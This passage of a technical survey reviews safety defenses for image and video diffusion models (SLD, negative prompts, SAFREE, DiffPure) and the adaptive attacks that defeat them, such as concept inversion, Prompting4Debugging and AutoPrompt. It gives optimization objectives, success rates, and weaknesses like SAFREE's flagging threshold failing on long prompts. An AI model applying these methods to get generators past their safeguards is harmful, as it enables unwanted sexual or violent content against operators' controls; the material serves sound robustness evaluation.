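To test SLD, Schramowski and colleagues built the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark from 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The prompts cover seven categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. The researchers generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checked them with two classifiers, NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for a wider range of inappropriate content. The table gives the share of images that at least one classifier flagged as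 inappropriate, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more similar to real ones.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Memory $s_m$ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| SLD-Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| SLD-Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
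| SLD-Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
| SLD-Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

A negative prompt with the same 20 terms reduced the rate to 18%. Only SLD's two stronger settings protect better than this, although Schramowski and colleagues write that negative prompts protect less well than SLD. SLD also has the advantage of letting an operator choose how much to alter the picture. The 9% for SLD-Max is about the same as the classifiers' false positive rate, so many of the flagged images were probably harmless.

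I2P tests ordinary use, since nobody wrote its prompts to get past SLD. The prompts often yield inappropriate images without openly describing them, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so they are hard for a word filter to catch.

The effect on image quality is harder to judge. FID rose by 30% from no defense to SLD-Max. But in a study by Schramowski and colleagues, people who compared images made with and without SLD rated the SLD image as good or better about 63% of the time at every strength. The paper concludes that SLD does not harm image quality. These ratings are weak evidence of how SLD affects requests close to the unwanted concept, where it has to change more. In the paper's examples, SLD-Medium turned nudity into a bikini, while the stronger settings produced more clothing, such as a dress.

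Sometimes the unwanted concept is closely tied to a harmless word. For the prompt "Japanese body", Stable Diffusion produced nudity more than 75% of the time, compared with an average of 35% over 50 countries. SLD-Strong reduced these rates to 12% and about 9%. One of SLD's designers told Computer Vision News (2023) that they could avoid nudity completely only by moving strongly away from the text prompt.

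### Concept inversion

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) attacked seven methods for removing a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five retrain or edit the model's weights, and the other two are negative prompts and SLD. The attacker can access the model's weights but may not change them, knows which defense is in use, and has a few example pictures of the concept and a fair amount of computing power.

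Pham and colleagues' attack, *concept inversion*, produces a soft prompt. It builds on Textual Inversion, which teaches a model a new "word" from a few example pictures. The word is an embedding vector, and Textual Inversion adjusts it until the network, given that vector, predicts the noise in those pictures well.

Pham and colleagues tested the objection that the attack might be teaching the model a new concept. They tried Textual Inversion on film characters that were common or rare in the training data, and on a small handwritten-digit model trained without zeros. It worked significantly worse for the rare characters and the missing digit. The objection matters mainly for the five methods that change the weights, because with a negative prompt or SLD the model can still draw the concept and the attack only has to get past the guidance.

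Standard Textual Inversion worked against the five weight-changing methods but failed against negative prompts. The one-axis example may explain why. Standard inversion finds a vector that describes the concept accurately and so scores about 1. Ordinary guidance would amplify that score to 7.5, but a negative prompt at 1 cancels almost all of the amplification, giving $1+7.5\,(1-1)=1$.

Pham and colleagues then included the defense in the objective. They searched for a vector $v$ that would make the defended prediction match what the undefended model would produce for the concept:

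$$\min_v\ \Big\|\big[\epsilon_\varnothing+s(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big]-\big[\epsilon_u+s(\epsilon_v-\epsilon_u)\big]\Big\|^2$$

On the axis, this means solving $1+7.5\,(x-1)=7.5$, so the vector's score must be about 1.87. A tester who tried only standard inversion would have concluded that negative prompts were robust.

SLD was harder to attack because its safety term at each step depends on all the earlier ones, and storing them all for the gradient calculation takes too much memory. Pham and colleagues approximated the term by calculating it at only some of the steps.

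The experiments tested whether the attack could bring back ten kinds of object, such as churches and chain saws, and the faces of Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie. The rates are the shares of generated images in which an automatic classifier recognized the object or person. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which fine-tunes the model's weights, is included for comparison.

| Defense | Objects, named in the prompt | Objects, after the attack | Faces, named in the prompt | Faces, after the attack |
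|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | – | 90.9% | – |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| SLD-Medium | 23.0% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 72.3% |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 0.4% | 60.7% |

For objects, the attack brought both guidance methods back to roughly the undefended rate. SLD-Medium slightly exceeded that rate, probably because a vector learned from pictures can represent an object better than its name does. Even before the attack, the guidance methods only partly blocked objects. With a negative prompt against French horns, the model still drew a recognizable one 62.4% of the time when asked, while ESD reduced this to zero.

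The attack overcame SLD-Weak, SLD-Medium and, in most cases, SLD-Strong. SLD-Max resisted it best of all the methods and settings tested. Pham and colleagues point out that SLD-Max can also completely change the content of the image, so some of its resistance comes from producing images that don't match the prompt. They also found that more GPU memory let them approximate the safety term better and strengthen the attack, so their results probably understate what an attacker with more memory could do to SLD-Max.

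### Searching for prompts that a user can type

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, looked for hard prompts, which any user of a service could enter. Their tool starts from a prompt $P$ that produces nudity on an undefended model but not on the defended one. It then searches for a new prompt $P^*$ that makes the defended model predict the same noise as the undefended model does for $P$:

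$$\min_{P^*}\ \big\|\epsilon_{\text{undefended}}(z_t,P)-\epsilon_{\text{defended}}(z_t,P^*)\big\|^2$$

If the two predictions matched at every step, the two models would produce the same image. The search works with continuous vectors but rounds them to real vocabulary tokens to evaluate them, following the method of Wen and colleagues. One version of the tool writes a prompt from scratch, and the other inserts extra tokens into the original prompt.

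Chin and colleagues began with 854 I2P prompts related to nudity. For each defense, they kept only the prompts that produced nudity without the defense and none with it. This left 204 prompts for SLD-Max, 112 for SLD-Strong and 209 for a negative prompt. They generated three images for each attack prompt and counted the defense as failing if NudeNet flagged any of them. The failure rate is therefore the attack success rate per prompt with three attempts.

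Across both versions combined, the failure rate was 52.66% for SLD-Max, 55.29% for SLD-Strong and 40.98% for the negative prompt. For SLD-Max on prompts from all the I2P categories, it was 40.93%.

These numbers are not a ranking of the defenses, because Chin and colleagues tested each defense on its own list of prompts, after removing every prompt that got through without an attack. They also tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but the negative prompt on version 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. Still, about half of the prompts that SLD had handled safely became unsafe when someone rewrote them with SLD in mind.

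The attack prompts were also reliable, whether an attacker found them or was given them. Chin and colleagues tried each successful prompt with ten new random starting points. Prompts from the write-from-scratch version of the attack produced unsafe images an average of 9.6 times out of ten against SLD-Max and 7.7 times against the negative prompt.

### Information obfuscation

Chin and colleagues then ran the search with the safeguard switched off, and switched it back on to test the prompts they had found. Although this search used less information about the defense, it found more prompts that worked.

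| Defense | New prompt, safeguard on during search | New prompt, safeguard off during search | Inserted tokens, safeguard on during search | Inserted tokens, safeguard off during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

(The 40.98% for SLD-Max in this table happens to equal the combined rate for the negative prompt given earlier. They are separate results.)

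The failure rate rose in all six comparisons, though by less than half a percentage point in one. Chin and colleagues call this *information obfuscation*, by analogy with the obfuscated gradients of image classifiers. They suggest that the safeguard limits which prompts the search can explore but leaves the prompts outside that range just as effective.

As with thermometer encoding, the attack with more information did worse, so the lower failure rates partly reflect the tester's difficulties. For SLD, the threshold and the cap are a plausible cause of these difficulties. In the one-axis example, the result jumps at the threshold, and a gradient does not show that a jump is coming. Chin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

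A simpler baseline, randomly shuffling the words of the original prompt, produced a failure rate of 27.74% against SLD-Max, slightly above the 25.67% from searching for a new prompt with the safeguard on. Human checkers rejected more of the shuffled images as false alarms (14%, compared with 8%), but even after allowing for this, the search did no better than shuffling. The 25.67% is therefore a poor estimate of how well SLD-Max resists attacks.

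This seems to contradict the result of Pham and colleagues, whose attack on negative prompts worked only after they included the defense, but the two attacks search different spaces. Pham and colleagues adjusted a continuous vector, and the negative prompt formula has no thresholds, so the defended system's gradient was useful. Chin and colleagues had to round to real tokens at every step, which makes the search rougher even before the defense adds difficulties. A tester can't know in advance which approach will work better and should try both.

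Chin and colleagues also varied the length of the attack prompts, with the safeguard off during the search. No length was best against every defense, and different lengths succeeded on different prompts. When they pooled the results of three lengths for the version of the attack that writes new prompts, the failure rate rose to 66.34% for SLD-Max, 77.98% for SLD-Strong and 60.01% for the negative prompt. Some of this increase comes from having three attack prompts per target instead of one, but a real attacker can also try several.

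Finally, they tried to repair the negative prompt by adding the attack prompts they had already found, then attacked it again. With inserted tokens and the safeguard on during the search, the failure rate fell by about half, from 20.36% to 10.05%. With the safeguard off during the search, it fell only from 32.46% to 23.44%. For new prompts with the safeguard off, it hardly changed, from 27.93% to 25.36%. A designer who ran only the first test would have greatly overestimated the repair. The tests also favored the defender, because each negative prompt included attack prompts found earlier for the same request, which an operator would not have for a new request.

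### Tests in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers mostly used SLD-Max as a baseline for newer defenses, and stronger attacks had appeared. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to add a readable suffix to a prompt so that the defended model produces unsafe images. This black-box attack also avoids a list of forbidden words and favors natural-sounding text, so word filters and gibberish filters are less likely to stop it.

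Liu and colleagues tested this on I2P prompts that SLD-Max had handled safely and that they had not used in training. They again generated three images per prompt. The paper's description of the success rule is reversed, apparently by mistake. A word filter discarded any attack prompt containing a forbidden term. The new attack succeeded on 70.5% of the nudity prompts, compared with 62.5% for the combined versions of Prompting4Debugging, which Liu and colleagues reran. On the violence prompts, the rates were 20.7% and 31.0%, respectively.

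For nudity, Liu and colleagues also measured what each part of the attack contributed. Adding only a fixed suggestive phrase to the prompts worked 6.5% of the time. Having an untrained language model continue from that phrase raised the rate to 39%, and training the model raised it to 70.5%. The trained model can write endings for new prompts without a separate search for each, so repeating the attack takes far less computation.

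Attacks on other defenses also worked against SLD-Max. Liu and colleagues tested SLD-Max on nudity prompts that had succeeded against three models with altered weights, and between 59% and 77% of them succeeded again. SLD-Max was the most vulnerable of the four defenses in this comparison, even though the prompts had not been optimized against it.

In *DiSCO* (August 2026), Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues tested SLD-Max on four static sets of attack prompts meant to produce nudity. They generated one image per prompt and judged the images with NudeNet. The attack success rate averaged 40.7% over the four sets, compared with 67.1% for undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two defenses that edit the model's weights did much better, at 11.7% and 12.7%.

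The rates behind this average differ widely between the prompt sets. SLD-Max still produced nudity for 72.6% of the prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that builds prompts around a representation of the unsafe concept, but for only 6.7% of the released Prompting4Debugging prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain the Ring-A-Bell result by noting that SLD steers away from a concept defined in words, and that attacks on the concept as a whole can get around this.

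In tests by Liu and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against SLD-Max only 2.5% of the time. The two papers used different prompts, but the word filter is probably the main reason for the gap, since Ring-A-Bell prompts often contain explicit terms. The 2.5% therefore measures SLD-Max and the word filter together.

*DiSCO* also proposes a way to strengthen SLD. If NudeNet flags an image, a language model searches for words that, when added to the prompt, move the output closer to a set of safe images and away from a set of unsafe ones. This reduced the average attack success rate against SLD-Max from 40.7% to 23.0%. However, NudeNet was used both to trigger the repair and to evaluate the result, and the four attack sets had not been optimized against the combined defense.

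SLD-Max also appears to reduce image quality more in recent comparisons than in the original user study. In *DTVI*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) measured how well images matched 3,000 harmless captions, using the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. The score fell from 31.32 without a defense to 29.28 with SLD-Max, the lowest score among the six defenses they compared. SLD-Max removed 84.5% of the unsafe images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced for ordinary sexual prompts from I2P, but only 43.1% of those it produced for a static set of prompts from the MMA-Diffusion attack.

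None of these three papers tested a negative prompt. Their SLD results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. SLD can be added to any latent diffusion model that uses classifier-free guidance, including video models such as Wan. The offset formula is the same for video models, but they have a different text encoder and a much larger latent, so the success rates from these image models can't be applied to them.

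## SAFREE and the projection of text embeddings

Negative prompts and SLD correct the noise prediction and leave the user's text embedding unchanged. SAFREE mainly changes the embedding, to reduce the unwanted meaning that reaches the network. Yoon, Yu and colleagues introduced the method in *SAFREE* (2024, accepted at ICLR 2025) and tested it on image and video models.

### Finding the unsafe tokens

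The operator first lists phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Pornography" for nudity. The embeddings of these phrases become the columns of a matrix $C$, whose span is the unsafe subspace. The matrix that extracts the part of any vector lying inside this subspace is

$$P_C=C\,(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$$

and $I-P_C$ extracts the remainder, which is at right angles to the subspace. (This is the $UU^\top$ of the earlier projection formula, written for columns that need not be orthonormal.)

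SAFREE then looks for the tokens that pull the prompt towards the subspace. For each token $i$, it averages the embeddings of all the other tokens to get $\bar p_{\setminus i}$ and measures how far this average lies from the subspace:

$$d_i=\big\|(I-P_C)\,\bar p_{\setminus i}\big\|$$

If removing a token leaves the rest of the prompt farther from the subspace, that token was pulling the prompt closer. SAFREE flags token $i$ when $d_i$ is more than 1% above the mean of the other distances. Suppose a four-token prompt has distances 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66. The threshold for the last token is $1.01\times0.60=0.606$, so SAFREE flags it. The threshold for each of the others is about 0.626, which is above 0.60, so SAFREE leaves them unchanged.

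To support this distance measure, Yoon and colleagues show that prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack lie closer to the nudity subspace than ordinary captions do. However, Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts from the text encoder's representation of nudity, so they would be expected to lie close. Prompts built in other ways might produce the same image without lying close to the subspace.

### The projection

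SAFREE replaces the embedding $p$ of each flagged token with

$$p_{\text{proj}}=P_{\mathcal I}\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

Here $I-P_C$ removes the unsafe component, and $P_{\mathcal I}$ then projects the result onto the span of the averages $\bar p_{\setminus i}$, so the new embedding remains a mixture of vectors from the user's prompt. Yoon and colleagues included this second projection because inserting unrelated vectors makes a prompt less coherent and the picture worse.

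The paper describes the result as orthogonal to the unsafe subspace, but two projections in a row do not guarantee this. Every token in the prompt is a linear combination of the averages, so $P_{\mathcal I}\,p=p$ and the formula simplifies to

$$p_{\text{proj}}=p-P_{\mathcal I}P_C\,p$$

SAFREE therefore subtracts only as much of the unsafe component as the prompt's own tokens can express. Suppose the embedding space has three axes, the first of them unsafe, and a prompt has a flagged token $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and one other token $(0,\,0,\,1)$. Removing the flagged token's unsafe component gives $(0,\,0.6,\,0)$. Projecting this back onto the span of the two tokens gives $(0.288,\,0.216,\,0)$. The unsafe coordinate has fallen from 0.8 to 0.288 rather than to zero, and the token still points in its original direction. The example shows that some of the unsafe component can come back, but it doesn't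 show how much would come back in real prompts, which have more tokens and hundreds of dimensions.

### How long the filter stays on

SAFREE uses the filtered embedding only for the early denoising steps. It calculates

$$t'=10\times\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,p_{\text{proj}})\big),\qquad \text{sigmoid}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and goes back to the original embedding after step $t'$, rounded to a whole number. A cosine of 1 gives $10\times0.5=5$ steps, a cosine of 0 gives 7.3, and a cosine of −1 gives 8.8. The filter thus stays on for between 5 and 9 steps.

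The projection narrows this range further. By the formulas above, the inner product of $p$ and $p_{\text{proj}}$ equals $\|(I-P_C)\,p\|^2$, so neither it nor the cosine can be negative. The filter therefore stays on for 5 to 7 steps.

Yoon and colleagues call this rule self-validating filtering. It is meant to filter harmful prompts for more steps and leave harmless ones nearly unchanged. But under the formula, the most harmful prompt gets only two more filtered steps than the most harmless one. In the paper's timing test, which used 100 steps, the network received the user's original embedding for more than 90 of them.

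Filtering only a few early steps works as well as it does because those steps determine much of the image. When Yoon and colleagues used the projection without the step rule, 41.7% of Prompting4Debugging prompts still produced nudity. With the rule, 46.1% did, a small increase given how few steps were filtered.

The software may not follow the published formula exactly. The *SAFREE* page for eval-learn, a third-party testing toolkit, gives the same upper limit of 10 but warns that the step rule works only for nudity and two artists' styles, the three concepts for which it is calibrated. The published formula has no concept-specific constant to calibrate. The page also describes the 1% setting as a scaling factor for the concept's embedding, whereas the paper uses it as the flagging threshold. Anyone who reports a test of SAFREE should therefore say which implementation they used.

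### Adjusting the frequencies

SAFREE also changes the features inside the denoising network. It computes these features for both the original and the filtered prompt and applies a Fourier transform, which separates broad structure (low frequencies) from fine detail (high frequencies). It then scales down some of the low frequencies in the filtered prompt's features.

The paper's text describes scaling down values that are smaller under the filtered prompt than under the original, but its equation scales down those that are larger. With this adjustment, the success rate of Prompting4Debugging prompts fell from 46.1% to 38.4%, but the rate for MMA-Diffusion prompts fell only from 59.8% to 58.5%. The complete method took 9.85 seconds per image, about the same as SLD-Max. A model altered by ESD, which adds no work during sampling, took 6.78 seconds.

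### Results on images

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity as the unwanted concept. The table gives attack success rates per prompt for five prompt sets. MACE fine-tunes the model, as ESD does, and RECE edits its weights with a formula.

| Prompt set | No defense | ESD | SLD-Max | RECE | MACE | SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 3.4% |
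| Prompting4Debugging | 98.7% | 75.0% | 74.2% | 38.1% | 14.6% | 38.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 52.8% | 57.0% | 13.4% | 7.6% | 11.4% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 87.3% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 18.3% | 58.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 76.1% | 47.9% | 65.5% | 17.6% | 28.2% |

SAFREE blocked much more than SLD-Max on all five sets and altered harmless pictures less. Its FID, measured against the undefended model's pictures, was 36.35, compared with 50.51 for SLD-Max. MACE blocked more than SAFREE on all five sets but had an FID of 52.24.

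The abstract of *SAFREE* claims a 22% reduction in unsafe content compared with other training-free methods, which matches the average relative improvement over the best competing training-free method on each set. RECE, which the paper counts as training-free, did marginally better than SAFREE on the Prompting4Debugging prompts, although the paper describes SAFREE as better than all other training-free methods on every attack.

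Yoon and colleagues also tested a simpler filter that replaced flagged tokens with an empty embedding and used neither the step rule nor the frequency adjustment. With this filter, 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded, compared with 58.5% for the complete method, but picture quality was slightly worse. The case for projecting tokens instead of deleting them therefore depends more on picture quality than on safety.

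Even so, the projection also alters images it isn't meant to change. In another experiment, the researchers used SAFREE to remove Van Gogh's style and asked GPT-4o to identify the artist behind each picture. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95% to 35% for Van Gogh prompts, but also from 95% to 85% for prompts naming other artists. SAFREE changed the pictures for these other artists more than any of the four methods it was compared with did.

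### Results on video

For video, Yoon and colleagues took 296 prompts in five categories from SafeSora, a dataset of prompts and generated videos. They tested ZeroScope, an older model, and CogVideoX-5B, a diffusion transformer. They gave GPT-4o 16 frames from each video and asked whether the video was unsafe. The paper reports percentages but not the number of prompts in each category. Only one set of category sizes adding up to 296 seems to fit those percentages, and the table includes it.

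| Category | Prompts | ZeroScope | ZeroScope with SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B | CogVideoX-5B with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 166 | 71.68% | 50.60% | 80.12% | 59.03% |
| Racism | 45 | 73.33% | 57.77% | 73.33% | 64.44% |
| Sexual content | 33 | 51.51% | 18.18% | 75.75% | 30.30% |
| Animal abuse | 27 | 66.66% | 37.03% | 92.59% | 48.14% |
| Terrorism | 25 | 76.00% | 52.00% | 76.00% | 56.00% |

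Over all 296 prompts, SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe videos from 79% to 55% for CogVideoX-5B, the newer model, and from 70% to 47% for ZeroScope. These prompts were plain requests, with no attack involved. The best result was for sexual content, where 25 of 33 prompts produced unsafe videos without SAFREE and 10 (30.30%) did with it. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate with SAFREE runs from about 17% to 47%.

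### Prompts made for other models

None of the prompts in these experiments was optimized against SAFREE. I2P contains prompts from ordinary users, and SafeSora contains direct requests. The remaining four sets of image prompts came from other researchers' earlier published attacks on different models.

The UnlearnDiffAtk row is a misleading comparison of this kind. *To Generate or Not?* (2023) introduced the attack and reported a 76.05% success rate against ESD. Yoon and colleagues report 76.1% for ESD, so they apparently reused the prompts from that attack. Even the undefended model produced nudity for fewer of these prompts, 69.7%, because the attack had optimized them against ESD. The row therefore compares ESD under an adaptive attack with SAFREE under a static one, and the gap between 76.1% and 28.2% doesn't show which defense is stronger.

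Static prompts also become less effective when the model changes. Without a defense, MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded 95.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 50.1% on Stable Diffusion XL. With SAFREE, the rates were 58.5% and 16.9%. The lower rate on Stable Diffusion XL with SAFREE is partly due to the prompts' poor fit to that model, and a new prompt search on it might raise the rate again.

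No white-box attack designed around SAFREE's projection appears to have been published. The closest is a black-box attack by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*. They tested it against six internal defenses, including SAFREE, and used the results of earlier queries to choose later prompts. The search therefore responds to the defended system, but they assume no knowledge of the defense, so the search does not exploit anything particular to SAFREE. *AEGIS* (2026) uses SAFREE as a comparison method, but its white-box adaptive attack targets the defense the paper proposes.

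### What a test of SAFREE would have to probe

A defense-aware test would have to examine how well the keywords cover the concept. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that more implicit prompts, and prompts in a "chain-of-thought style", can still get unsafe content past SAFREE, but they do not measure how often this happens.

The flagging rule needs a separate test, because SAFREE never projects a token that it has not flagged. Prompt length matters here. Suppose one of $N$ tokens lies entirely inside the unsafe subspace and all the others share a single harmless embedding. Leaving out the unsafe token then gives a distance larger than the others by a factor of

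$$\frac{N-1}{N-2}$$

This is 12.5% larger for 10 tokens and 1.3% larger for 77, the most that Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts. At 102 tokens the difference is exactly 1%, and SAFREE would no longer flag even this token. Real embeddings are less uniform, so the true limit will differ. But Yoon and colleagues used the 1% threshold in all their experiments, and video models often accept much longer prompts. A test on video should check whether the rule still flags the right tokens at those lengths.

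Testers should also measure how much of the unsafe component remains after the second projection, and whether unsafe content returns once the sampler goes back to the original embedding. They should make the second measurement at several sampling lengths, since seven filtered steps are 14% of a 50-step run but only 7% of a 100-step run.

SAFREE flags tokens with a yes-or-no rule and rounds the number of filtered steps, and either could obstruct a gradient search. A tester should therefore also try smooth approximations of both operations and a search with SAFREE switched off.

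### An attack and a defense from the same subspace

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, tested a similar projection against attacks optimized after the projection was in place. They used models whose developers had already changed the weights to erase a concept. Their attack, SubAttack, learns soft prompts from example pictures, as concept inversion does, but it builds each vector as a non-negative combination of existing vocabulary embeddings, so a person can see which words it contains. After finding one vector, it removes that direction from the vocabulary embeddings and searches again, until it has five vectors at right angles to each other.

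The matching defense, SubDefense, learns such vectors and projects their span out of every embedding in the vocabulary. It uses the same formula as SAFREE, $(I-P_C)\,p$, but derives the subspace from a successful attack instead of a keyword list. SubDefense also acts on the text encoder's input vectors, whereas SAFREE acts on its output vectors.

Chen and colleagues tested SubDefense by running SubAttack and concept inversion again from scratch on the defended model. Replaying the vectors used to build the defense would have made it look perfect, because the projection turns each of them into zero. The table shows the results for nudity on ESD with 100 directions removed. Each rate is the share of 900 pairs of prompt and starting noise on which the attack succeeded, and SubAttack succeeds on a pair if any of its five vectors works.

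| Attack | ESD | ESD with SubDefense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.11% | 0.0% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 51.11% | 4.56% |
| SubAttack | 97.56% | 42.33% |
| Concept inversion | 85.11% | 75.67% |

SubDefense stopped ordinary prompts completely and UnlearnDiffAtk almost completely, but concept inversion succeeded three quarters of the time. Concept inversion can use any vector, including ones that no mixture of vocabulary words could produce. SubDefense projects this vector too, but a new search finds another that works outside the removed subspace. Removing more directions eventually reduced the attack's success rate to 8.89%, but the model's performance on harmless prompts declined more sharply beyond 100 directions.

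On UCE, another model with edited weights, Chen and colleagues removed only 20 directions. SubAttack's success rate fell from 81.67% to 34.11%, but UnlearnDiffAtk's fell only from 78.22% to 73.55%. With so few directions removed, the defense protected mainly against SubAttack, the attack it was derived from, and testing against SubAttack alone would not have revealed this.

The words that make up the vectors also matter for a keyword defense. For a model altered to erase garbage trucks, they included "dumpster" and "landfill". For nudity, they were mostly explicit synonyms in the original Stable Diffusion and indirect associations in strongly altered models. Vectors learned on the altered models also worked on the original more than 80% of the time, so the original has these indirect associations too, and a list of explicit keywords may not cover them. Chen and colleagues tested soft prompts,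 mostly on altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their success rates do not carry over to SAFREE.

### Conflicts between kinds of harm

A keyword subspace can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, a paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, studied what happens when an operator tries to block several kinds of harm at once. They took 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts from a video safety benchmark, T2VSafetyBench, and ran them on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then varied the keywords that they gave to the defense. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports these shares of harmful images for SAFREE:

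| Keywords | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| Violence | 68.8% | 22.0% |
| Hate | 72.6% | 41.0% |
| Hate and sexual content | 41.0% | 31.0% |
| All seven categories | 63.0% | 26.6% |

SAFREE halved the rate for sexual prompts, to 32.6%, when its keywords covered only sexual content, but it gave almost no protection against them when the keywords covered all seven categories (63.0%). SLD showed the same pattern more strongly, with rates of 3.2% and 48.8%. Chance could explain much of SAFREE's increase from 67.2% to 72.6% with "hate" keywords, but the gap between 32.6% and 63.0% is far too large for chance to explain much of it.

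Xiang and colleagues attribute these failures to safety directions that conflict and partly cancel when combined. This explanation makes sense for SLD, which computes a single direction from the whole list, but it fits SAFREE less well. If each keyword adds a column to $C$, the subspace for all seven categories contains the one for sexual content, so $I-P_C$ removes at least as much as it would for sexual content alone.

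The flagging rule is a more likely cause. A larger subspace can only shorten the distances $d_i$, but it may shorten some more than others. In the earlier four-token example, the distances might change from 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.66 to 0.40, 0.40, 0.58 and 0.45. SAFREE would then flag the third token and no longer filter the fourth. This explanation remains a guess because the experiments did not test the flagging and the projection separately.

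SAFREE's harmful rate also depends on how the keywords are worded. Across all the benchmark's prompts, it was 41.5% with the default list, 36.2% with synonyms and 49.4% with more abstract terms.

To avoid the conflict, Xiang and colleagues use only one category at a time. For SAFREE, they project the prompt away from each category's subspace in turn and choose the category that leaves the shortest remainder. This reduced the harmful rate on T2VSafetyBench only from 41.5% to 37.5%, while a similar rule for SLD reduced it from 25.2% to 9.8%. The rule for SAFREE may favor categories with more keywords, because their larger subspaces tend to leave shorter remainders whatever the prompt is about. An attacker could also target the choice of category, since SAFREE offers little protection when it filters for the wrong harm. Xiang and colleagues tested the rule on fixed benchmarks, without an attack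 aimed at it.

They also measured SAFREE on I2P with the default keywords and found a harmful rate of 20.0%, compared with the 3.4% that Yoon and colleagues reported. The 3.4% is for nudity alone, with SAFREE set to filter nudity. The 20.0% covers all seven categories, and an image counts as harmful if either NudeNet or Q16 flags it.

Each example video in *SAFREE* is paired with one unsafe concept that matches its prompt, such as animal abuse or terrorism. If Yoon and colleagues matched the keywords to the category throughout, the 30.30% rate for sexual content on CogVideoX-5B applies to an operator who knows in advance which harm a user will request. A public service would have to filter for all five categories at once, and its rate could be considerably higher.

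## Defenses whose authors ran their own adaptive tests

SAFREE's designers tested it on prompts made for other models. Other designers attack their own defense before publishing it, which is a much better test if they attack it well. SafeGuider, PromptSafe and AEGIS, three defenses for image generators, all had low attack success rates in such tests. DiffPure, an earlier defense for image classifiers, did too, but other researchers later attacked it again and cut its measured robustness by about a third.

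### DiffPure and its re-evaluations

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) presented DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before a classifier labels them. DiffPure adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image, then runs the denoising process to recover a clean one. An attacker's changes are tiny, so the noise should drown them out while leaving the main shapes visible. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise increases. But too much noise also erases the image's content, so DiffPure has to use a noise level at which some of the attacker's changes may survive.

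A serious test of DiffPure needs gradients through the whole system. Ordinary back-propagation stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. DiffPure's own test used the *adjoint method* instead, which works backwards from the finished picture and recalculates the path as it goes, so memory use stays constant. The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 70.64% (as reported in *DiffAttack*, 2023), which was higher than adversarial training had achieved.

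Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, back-propagated directly through the denoising steps and measured an accuracy of 46.84%, which is 27.54 points lower than under the same kind of attack with adjoint gradients. *DiffAttack* measured 46.88% with a different method, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another estimate of 45.83%. Because these separate evaluations agree closely, the original figure was probably wrong, although a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

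The adjoint method gives the true gradient only if the recalculated path matches the one the image took. Nie and colleagues had noted that this requires the numerical error to be small, but errors can add up over dozens of steps. Later researchers avoided the problem with *gradient checkpointing*, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the others. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it on DiffPure and a similar method, GDMP, and found both weaker than first claimed.

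Nie and colleagues had used AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks for comparing defenses. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack was less effective against diffusion purification than plain gradient steps averaged over the defense's randomness.

### Averaging gradients over randomness

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so the classifier may label the same picture correctly once and wrongly the next time. An attacker wants a picture that fails on average. If $f_r$ is the defended system with noise $r$ and $L$ is the classifier's error, the attacker tries to increase the expected error over all possible draws. In practice the attacker samples $k$ draws and averages their gradients:

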